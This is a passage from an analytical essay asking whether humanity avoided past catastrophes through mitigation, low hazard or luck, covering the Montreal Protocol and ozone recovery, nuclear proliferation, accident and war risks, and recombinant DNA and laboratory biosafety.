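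Ultraviolet radiation also damages plants, which store carbon. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Paul Young and colleagues modelled how vegetation would respond to the ultraviolet radiation in a world without the treaty. By the end of the century, plants and soils in the model held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. That would have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and warmed the world by an extra 0.5 to 1 degree. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and including their direct effect brought the extra warming to about 2.5 degrees. The range for carbon is wide because it is uncertain how plants respond to ultraviolet. Most field experiments have simulated much milder ozone loss than the model did, so the late-century figures are extrapolations.

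### Checking the models against sunlight

Researchers can observe several of the steps in the simulation, though not the simulated world itself. McKenzie and colleagues gathered ultraviolet measurements from 17 sites between Greenland and the South Pole, nine of which had at least twenty years of data. They used the UV index, which weights sunlight by its power to burn skin.

Researchers first calculated the expected UV index from measured ozone and compared it with readings from instruments on the ground. The two agreed well, so UV can be calculated reliably from ozone. The researchers then compared the measurements with two independent climate models that simulated a world without the treaty. In those simulations, the UV index at mid-latitudes rose by about 20 per cent between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, and roughly quadrupled by 2100. The measured peak values at clean-air sites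 stayed almost constant, and may have fallen slightly in the southern hemisphere.

Both models have errors, but the known ones mostly understate the avoided harm. They tend to simulate too much ozone, by an average of 8 per cent in one model and 2 per cent in the other between 45°S and 45°N. In one of them, this makes the UV index about 10 per cent too low at the latitude of southern New Zealand. The errors are larger near the poles, where small temperature differences greatly change the chemistry. No high-quality ultraviolet measurements exist from before the early 1990s, so the rise in ultraviolet radiation that probably occurred in the 1980s is reconstructed from ozone data.

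We can rule out a false alarm because of the chemistry and because the same kind of model reproduces the real atmosphere when it uses real chlorine levels. Without this evidence, the flat readings would look like a false alarm. But the simulation also depends on an assumption about how much CFC people would have gone on making, and no measurement of sunlight can test that.

### Would emissions have fallen anyway?

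Chipperfield and colleagues doubt the long-range scenarios. They write that it seems "quite unlikely" that emissions would have kept growing at the assumed rates until mid-century without some policy action as evidence of damage mounted. An Arctic ozone hole in 2011, for instance, would have exposed people in the far north to much stronger ultraviolet radiation, and it is hard to imagine governments ignoring it for another forty years.

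This means the treaty deserves less credit, but mitigation in general may deserve just as much. If the United States and Europe had banned CFCs on their own, or customers had boycotted them, the reason would have been the danger to the ozone layer, so those actions would also count as mitigation. The low-hazard explanation holds only if CFCs would have fallen out of use for unrelated reasons, such as a cheaper refrigerant.

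There is some evidence that companies would have given up CFCs without the treaty. Hydrocarbon propellants were cheap and worked well in many spray cans, and some electronics companies found cleaning methods that cost less than CFC solvents. But those companies looked for alternatives because regulators were about to phase out the solvents. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, ended its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. For refrigerators and insulating foam, the alternatives generally cost more at first, and no company had much reason to switch before its competitors did.

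National bans and consumer pressure had also been tried between 1974 and 1987. They worked on spray cans, which people could see and easily do without, but a shopper choosing a television could not tell which solvent had cleaned its circuit boards. Total emissions dipped in the late 1970s and began to rise again in the early 1980s. The discovery of the ozone hole would probably have led to stronger national laws, but without the Protocol's trade rules, each government would have worried about losing the market to foreign producers.

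The Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as feedstocks, meaning ingredients for making other chemicals, so this use can be compared with the uses it does restrict. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they found feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Emissions are therefore around nineteen times what a 0.5 per cent leak from the volume used in 2000 would have been. Over a similar period, the world all but eliminated the restricted uses.

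The comparison is imperfect because negotiators exempted feedstocks, thinking them harmless, and some of the growth comes from making the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Still, the growth is evidence against the idea that industry was about to stop using these substances, and the leak rate gradually rose where no rule limited it.

Without the treaty, countries would more plausibly have passed patchy national laws in the 1990s and reached a global agreement some time after the first Arctic hole. That delay would still have been harmful. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen only about a third of the way back to their pre-hole level since peaking around 2000. Starting later, from a higher peak, would have meant a deeper loss of ozone, and most people alive when the cuts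 began would not have lived to see the recovery.

### The foam factories of eastern China

One lapse in compliance shows both the commercial temptation to break the treaty and how enforcement works. Production of CFC-11, once a standard gas for blowing insulating foam, was supposed to have ended everywhere by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its atmospheric concentration was falling only half as fast as it had been before 2012. Somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, which raised global emissions by roughly a quarter.

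Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in 2019, using air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the winds that had carried the air there. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Chinese foam makers had admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global and Chinese emissions had dropped back to about their earlier levels, soon enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

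The extra emissions were only a few per cent of annual global emissions in the late 1980s, so the lack of visible harm is weak evidence of how dangerous CFC-11 is. It is more informative that some companies still preferred CFC-11 when it was illegal and substitutes had been on the market for years. The lapse ended because scientists noticed it and a government acted, which supports the mitigation explanation. The scientists were also lucky that the two stations were downwind of the factories. No comparable network covers much of South America, Africa or central Asia, and scientists never located the source of the rest of the increase.

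### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish an assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year. Reimann and colleagues estimate that leaks of ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks could delay recovery at mid-latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven).

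The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and Newman estimates that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

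Scientists need long, unbroken measurements to distinguish the effects of weather on ozone from those of chemistry. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the number of ground stations is falling. At their November meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how host countries would run them. A second CFC-11 episode might therefore take longer to notice than the first.

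### Grave harm or the end of civilisation?

Skin cancer deaths would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which is 1.2 billion deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates 2.3 million deaths in the United States, which has about a twenty-fifth of the world's people. At the same rate, some 58 million people would die worldwide over about two centuries, less than a twentieth of the threshold. That figure is probably too high, because darker skin gives most of the world's people more protection.

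Food shortages could more plausibly have caused a catastrophe on that scale. In one of the simulations that McKenzie and colleagues used, the peak UV index exceeded 40 over more than 70 per cent of the globe by 2100. Health agencies class 11 as extreme. Crops, livestock and plankton would have faced this radiation as well as 2.5 degrees of additional warming. None of these studies models harvests or famine, so we can't estimate a death toll from them, but a collapse in food production is conceivable.

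Reaching that point would have taken about a century of growing emissions, while the damage became steadily more obvious. The intrinsic hazard to civilisation may have been substantial, but it is far-fetched to think that people would have done nothing for a century without the Montreal Protocol. The treaty very probably prevented millions of cancers and serious damage to ecosystems. It may have prevented much worse, but the claim that it saved civilisation depends on the least reliable decades of the simulations.

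Luck also played a part, mostly in which chemicals industry happened to develop. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Because bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine, the world could then have had an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it. With chlorine, the first severe loss appeared over Antarctica, where almost no one lives, and people had time to respond.

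For harms short of the end of civilisation, the ozone case is strong evidence that mitigation protected us, rather than that the hazard was low. The mechanism is known, the models match the measured atmosphere, and emissions grew where rules were absent or broken. The case is much weaker evidence about civilisation-ending dangers. Regulators also had unusual advantages with CFCs, because few companies made them, there were workable substitutes, instruments can detect the gas from hundreds of kilometres away, and the damage built up over decades.

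## How much of nuclear survival is owed to safeguards?

The evidence on nuclear weapons is patchier than the evidence on CFCs, because nobody can model what Kennedy or Khrushchev would have done in 1962 if one more thing had gone wrong. It also differs across three dangers, each with its own safeguards: the weapons could have spread to dozens of countries, one could have gone off by accident, or the countries that had them could have gone to war.

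Among nuclear dangers, only war could plausibly reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block the sunlight that crops need. Other researchers expect much less soot. Nuclear accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons threaten civilisation mainly by making such a war more likely.

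### Why only nine countries have the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear industry. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

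The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The IAEA has more than 275 of them for some 190 countries, and their basic method is bookkeeping. They count fuel rods and containers of powder, measure what is inside, and compare the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. For each site and period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

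Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should hold 110. If inspectors find only 102, 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. How often inspectors check depends on how fast someone could turn the material into a weapon. IAEA training slides give a goal of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and twelve months for material that would need much more processing.

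Bookkeeping is imprecise. At a large plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The books also cover only what a country declares. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on a site that inspectors regularly visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. It gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for certain other inspections. According to the agency, countries that accept the protocol must also report on their uranium mines, fuel research and exports of sensitive equipment, and inspectors can take environmental samples outside declared sites.

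The Additional Protocol is adaptive mitigation, and not every country has adopted it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 188 countries without nuclear weapons at the end of 2024. Of these, 137 had both the basic safeguards agreement and the protocol, 47 had only the basic agreement, and four had neither. Even where both are in force, the IAEA often cannot rule out secret nuclear work. A table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that IAEA inspectors concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries, but could confirm this only for declared material in another 61.

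In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said that fifteen to twenty-five might have it in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a test-ban treaty, and forecasts like his were based more on which countries could build a bomb than on which wanted one. But the political scientist Philipp Bleek has counted about thirty countries that at least explored the idea. Six had built weapons by 1967, and only four more have done so in the six decades since, even though the technology became cheaper and better known.

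Cost alone does not explain which countries built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, while Sweden, Canada, West Germany and Japan could have afforded them and did not. Alliances explain some of these cases better. West Germany and Japan had American protection and so had less need for their own weapons, though Britain and France had the same protection and built them anyway. When South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes in the 1970s, Washington threatened to withdraw its support, and both eventually gave in. If we classify measures by their purpose, the American guarantee counts mostly as baseline, because it existed to deter the Soviet Union, but the threat to withdraw it counts as mitigation.

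The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to judge. A country that doesn't want a bomb loses nothing by signing. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left in 2003, which may only mean that countries set on having the bomb avoid the treaty. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how interested each country was in the bomb before it joined, and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. That is decent evidence that the treaty helped, although nobody can measure a government's private ambitions very well.

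Nuclear safeguards depend on the physical fact that a nuclear bomb can't be made from common materials. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try closing physics departments and confiscating glass and batteries, but someone would leak or rediscover the secret, and people would hide some of the materials. Even Bostrom's optimistic version ends with many ruined cities and a police state.

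A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a reactor and a chemical separation plant or a large set of centrifuges. A few hundred inspectors can keep track of a scarce metal that passes through a limited number of buildings, but no number of inspectors could keep track of glass if bombs could be made from it. The difficulty of making the material reduces the danger even without safeguards, and it also makes safeguards possible. The NPT would have been useless against a bomb that was easy to make, and anyone who cites the treaty as proof that treaties can contain dangerous technologies should mention this.

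Inspectors can also lose access. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025, according to IAEA (2025). It last estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. With further enrichment, that would be enough for around ten bombs. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not said what happened to this stock, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency aims to check such material every month, but it has not been able to for seventeen months.

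The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared to it the day before the war. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In September, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Tehran wanted to fast-track a bill to leave the treaty. The inspections did produce the figure of 440 kilograms, and without them the world would not know what to look for. But inspectors can only raise the alarm. Stopping a determined government takes pressure from other governments, which in Iran's case has included two wars.

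The mitigation explanation fits the slow spread of nuclear weapons among countries fairly well, though American pressure probably did as much as the inspectors. Low hazard is a better explanation for terrorists, because no terrorist group has come close to producing fissile material itself, so safeguards only had to make it hard to steal.

The slow spread of nuclear weapons also limited the number of possible nuclear wars. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that could fight each other, while twenty-five would make 300. Most of those pairs would have had no quarrel, though, and Kenneth Waltz thought more nuclear states might even make the world safer.

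### One switch at Goldsboro

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which has to go off evenly around the nuclear core to produce a nuclear explosion. A fire, bullet or crash would usually set off the explosive at one spot. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if this would almost certainly not cause a nuclear explosion. Under the American standard, the chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million.

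Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They are meant to stop thieves and rogue officers, and don't make the weapon more stable in a fire. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, after members of Congress found lone sentries guarding American bombs on allied aircraft. The locks were a precaution, since nobody had stolen or misused one of these weapons.

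Early bombs were safer in one respect, because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosive until they needed it. In the late 1950s the military switched to weapons with the core sealed inside, which were always ready. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that the Joint Chiefs of Staff called their risk of accidental detonation negligible, and that a briefing officer told President Eisenhower in August 1958 that the probability "approaches zero". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety equipment, were less sure. In a 1959 study, they described safety as a matter of playing percentages, because forces on constant alert could not also be perfectly safe.

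In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The breakup pulled out safety pins much as a deliberate release would have, and both bombs began their arming sequence. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps, but the crew had left its arming switch on "safe", and that switch prevented it from detonating. The other fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact knocked its switch to "armed", but also damaged the contacts that the bomb needed to detonate.

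People who trust the safeguards can point out that the switch on the first bomb worked as its designers intended. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, drew the opposite lesson. In a 1969 memo quoted by KVPR (2013), he wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. Arms Control Wonk (2013) adds that Jones found three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. The same type of switch had also failed in other incidents, according to the National Security Archive.

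Jones's argument is stronger, because the devices were not independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four devices has a one in ten chance of failing in a crash. If they fail independently, all four will fail in one crash in 10,000. If the crash always disables three of them, the chance that all four fail is one in ten. A designed safeguard did stop the first bomb, so Goldsboro is evidence for mitigation. But the margin was much thinner than the designers had planned, and luck determined whether a stray current reached the wrong wire during the break-up.

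The evidence for one-point safety is more reassuring. In a test in Nevada in December 1957, engineers set off the explosive in a device called Coulomb-C at a single point, and it produced a nuclear yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT. Designers changed later weapons to remove this hazard. When B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, the explosive in six bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Six successes alone cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 39 per cent, and most of the confidence comes from the physics and the laboratory tests.

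The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on constant alert after the Thule crash, seven years after Goldsboro. Around the same time, officials set a new standard requiring that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation anywhere in an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons be at most one in a million a year. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a fire or crash. Senior officials decided that more studies were enough for the time being, since no accidental detonation had ever happened. About thirty years without a detonation could not justify that conclusion, because by the rule of three it would take three million such years to show that the arsenal met the standard. The engineers found the officials' attitude disturbing, and later named four weapon types that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted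 their recommendations in principle in 1979, but all four types were still a concern in 1986.

Mitigation best explains most of the record on accidents, though luck played a visible part in the years when sealed weapons were new and bombers flew them around the clock. This judgement rests almost entirely on American documents. Much less is public about Soviet accidents, and hardly anything about those of Pakistan or North Korea.

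### Why the great powers never fought

John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would have kept the peace without the bomb. The winners of the Second World War were broadly content with the result, everyone remembered the destruction, and even a conventional war between them would have been ruinous. Mueller compares nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more horrible to think about, but anyone who wants to live will avoid both. This is a low-hazard explanation, because it holds that nobody had much reason to use the weapons, terrible as they were.

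Testing whether the memory of a ruinous war was enough to keep the peace after 1945 would require a Cold War without nuclear weapons. The closest comparison is the period after 1918, when Europeans had just as fresh a memory of such a war and began another within 21 years. Mueller replies that almost no one in Germany except Hitler would have started the second war. That may be right, but then the peace after 1945 depended on nobody like Hitler coming to power in a major country, which is partly a matter of luck.

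In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz credited the bomb itself. He argued that leaders blunder into conventional wars because they expect to win with few losses, and that no leader can expect this against an enemy who can destroy several cities in retaliation. A few warheads that would survive a first strike are enough to pose that threat. The record fits his theory quite well. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. These fights between nuclear states all stayed limited. Waltz's theory also needs evidence that leaders who wanted to go further held back because of the bomb. Some comes from 1962, when Kennedy turned down the air strikes on Cuba that his military chiefs recommended, and the tapes of the meetings record much worry about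 escalation.

But deterrence also helped to cause the missile crisis, because there would have been no crisis without the missiles. Deterrence also requires a country to be able to strike back quickly, which is why armed bombers were flying over North Carolina. Even if Waltz is right about deliberate attacks, his argument does not cover a war that nobody chose.

Scott Sagan searched American military archives for such cases and reported them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that accidents are unavoidable in organisations whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where one failure quickly leads to the next. Adding safety devices can make this worse because they add parts. One night during the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm.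 Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin sounded as the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

The bomber that crashed near Thule was itself part of a safety system. Its crew was monitoring an early-warning radar so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, they could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. If a bomb on board had detonated, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the aircraft sent to check on it, and would have had good reason to think an attack had begun.

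Sagan's archival evidence shows that safety systems failed in ways their designers had missed, but it cannot show how close any failure came to war, since something stopped each one. Someone who trusts the system will say that this is what layers of protection are for. The disagreement is about the chance that a serious false alarm leads to war. If there were twenty such alarms and each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the total risk was about 18 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it was 64 per cent. As with the twenty technologies, twenty alarms without a war are too few to rule out either rate.

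Pelopidas, who thinks scholars underrate luck, counts a peaceful outcome as lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control over the weapons, or happened because that control failed. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, the exhausted captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. American safeguards could not have covered a weapon the Americans did not know about. Pelopidas needs good evidence that, in cases like this one, the weapon would otherwise have been used. That evidence is often thin, and other Soviet officers have disputed Orlov's account.

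Treaties have done less to prevent war than to limit its size and let each side know what weapons the other has. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving them without a mutual limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits and Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China.

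Diplomacy on the NPT is also stuck. In May the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence about Iran. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

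Fear of retaliation probably did more than any treaty to prevent a deliberate nuclear war. Luck is a more plausible explanation for the absence of war by mistake than for the limited spread of weapons or the absence of accidental explosions, because the outcome sometimes depended on one officer's judgement or on facts that the people in charge did not know. The Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb 77 years ago. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long was 93 per cent if the risk was 0.1 per cent a year, and 21 per cent if it was 2 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure, but only by about 4 to 1. Over the next hundred years, the lower figure would mean roughly a one in ten chance of nuclear war, and the higher figure nearly nine in ten.

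## Did biosafety rules contain a real danger?

The danger of a hydrogen bomb was obvious in 1961. The biologists who began splicing genes a decade later did not know whether their work was dangerous, and they took precautions against organisms that did not yet exist. Altering the genes of ordinary laboratory bacteria has since proved much safer than many people feared, but work with germs already known to cause epidemics has repeatedly infected people.

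### From one halted experiment to a set of rules

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, into a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected that the altered bacteria might escape and colonise people. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he called off the experiment in early 1972.

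Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that many early gene splicers were slow to see the danger because they were biochemists and molecular biologists who had never learned to handle germs. Some pipetted liquids by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the sink.

In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and it set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Some scientists thought this unnecessary, but all of them complied.

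The following February, scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the experiments. Lawyers and journalists came too. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how the scientists might be legally liable if their work harmed anyone, and Berg recalls that some "blanched". The next day they voted overwhelmingly to lift the moratorium, match the precautions to each experiment's estimated risk, and not do the most dangerous experiments.

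The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria that scientists had weakened so they would die without a nutrient that only the laboratory supplied. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but followed them, often more strictly than universities did.

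### Did Asilomar succeed?

Katja Grace wrote *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI and wanted to know whether scientists had ever prevented the dangers of a new technology. She separates several questions that people often conflate, starting with whether the dangers were real. They turned out to be close to non-existent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

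Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Berg says they overestimated the risks but had no data, so caution was sensible. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the call for a moratorium, soon changed his mind, and later called the whole exercise a mistake. Bernard Davis had already made one good argument for safety, that engineered bacteria would compete poorly with wild ones. But nobody at Asilomar knew how often organisms exchange DNA in nature, and that frequency is now a main reason to think artificial exchanges are unremarkable. Grace finds no strong evidence either way, and tentatively sides with most scientists at the time, who thought the risk worth acting on.

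The precautions mostly worked as planned. Everyone observed the moratorium, the conference agreed on rules, and laboratories adopted them. The weakened bacteria were a partial failure. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that his group retested the method decades later and found that such bacteria could sometimes survive outside the laboratory.

It is harder to say whether the rules would have prevented a disaster if the danger had been real. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, but how much depends on the kind of harm. Rules that work well against recurring harms can be nearly useless when a single escape would be catastrophic. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and safety rules halve the rate. If it gives people a brief stomach ache, the rules halve the problem. If one escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. To keep the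 chance of an escape in ten years below 1 per cent, the rules would have to prevent more than 99.99 per cent of escapes.

The scientists could have put more experiments in the stricter categories if the evidence had looked worse. Grace is less sure that they would have shut down much of their own field. Many of them wanted to keep the government out, and a few believed on principle that nobody should ever restrict science. Several participants noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

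The conference did improve general laboratory safety, because the guidelines forced newcomers to learn how to handle germs. Much of Grace's evidence comes from participants, who may remember their own conduct favorably. When MIRI published the study, it noted that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions.

### Years of looser rules

NIH relaxed the guidelines step by step as evidence came in. By 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research, and some high schools now teach the techniques. Relaxing the rules can help show whether the research was harmless or the rules had been containing a real danger, and in this case no harm appeared. No harm had appeared in the strict years either, even though containment was leakier than intended because the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed.

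The large number of experiments does not settle whether the danger was real. By the rule of three, 100 million harmless experiments put the upper limit on the risk at about 3 in 100 million per experiment, a rate that would produce about three disasters in the next 100 million.

The lack of small harms is more informative. If gene splicing often produced dangerous organisms, laboratory workers would have fallen ill first, and there would be records of their cases. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* found few reports of infections or accidents involving genetically modified organisms, but many reports of infections from traditional research laboratories. Biology also explains why there are so few. Genes move between organisms in nature, and most changes people make to a wild microbe leave it less able to survive outside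 the laboratory.

The low-hazard explanation therefore fits most recombinant DNA work, but not all of it, because NIH loosened the rules first where the work looked safest, so the clean record consists largely of routine experiments. Church mentions that scientists altered a mousepox virus expecting to make it less harmful, and made it more harmful instead. Deliberate misuse is a separate danger, and the Asilomar organisers left it off the agenda. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons programme had used gene splicing to try to make germs more dangerous.

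There was still a case for acting in 1975. The physical risk was tiny, as with Teller's worry about the atmosphere, but the scientists had to decide based on what they knew at the time. Berg says the members of his committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but none of them could say it was zero. Too much caution was also much easier to correct than too little, because NIH could loosen an unnecessary rule within a year or two, but nobody could recall a bacterium that had settled in people's intestines. The organisers therefore proposed strict rules at first, with a review at least once a year.

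The delay held up useful research. Watson recalled spending a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science, and the same techniques later gave diabetics human insulin. The precautions were a good bet largely because they were temporary. Keeping the 1976 rules for another thirty years would have been hard to defend as evidence against them accumulated.

### Germs already known to be dangerous

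Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century, so its danger is clear without laboratory records. For germs like this, the only open question is how well laboratories contain them.

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill with it in Birmingham, England. She was a medical photographer at the university and worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died a month later. Her mother caught the disease and recovered, and health officials prevented further spread by isolating and vaccinating the two women's contacts. Official investigators thought the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. Other experts disputed this, and a court cleared the university of breaking safety law. The virus almost certainly came from the laboratory, but how it reached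 Parker is still unknown.

The respiratory disease SARS killed nearly 800 people before health authorities stopped its spread in July 2003. Over the next year it infected laboratory staff at least six times. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists one case in Singapore, one in Taiwan at a laboratory with the highest containment level, and four at a single laboratory in China. The Singapore and Taiwan infections did not spread. In China a researcher infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. The authorities quarantined hundreds of people and ended the outbreak within weeks.

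These lapses show that the hazard was real, that even very good laboratories can fail, and that public health measures outside the laboratory can contain the damage. Quarantine worked well because people with SARS are most infectious once they are visibly ill. It would have worked much less well against a virus that spreads before symptoms appear.

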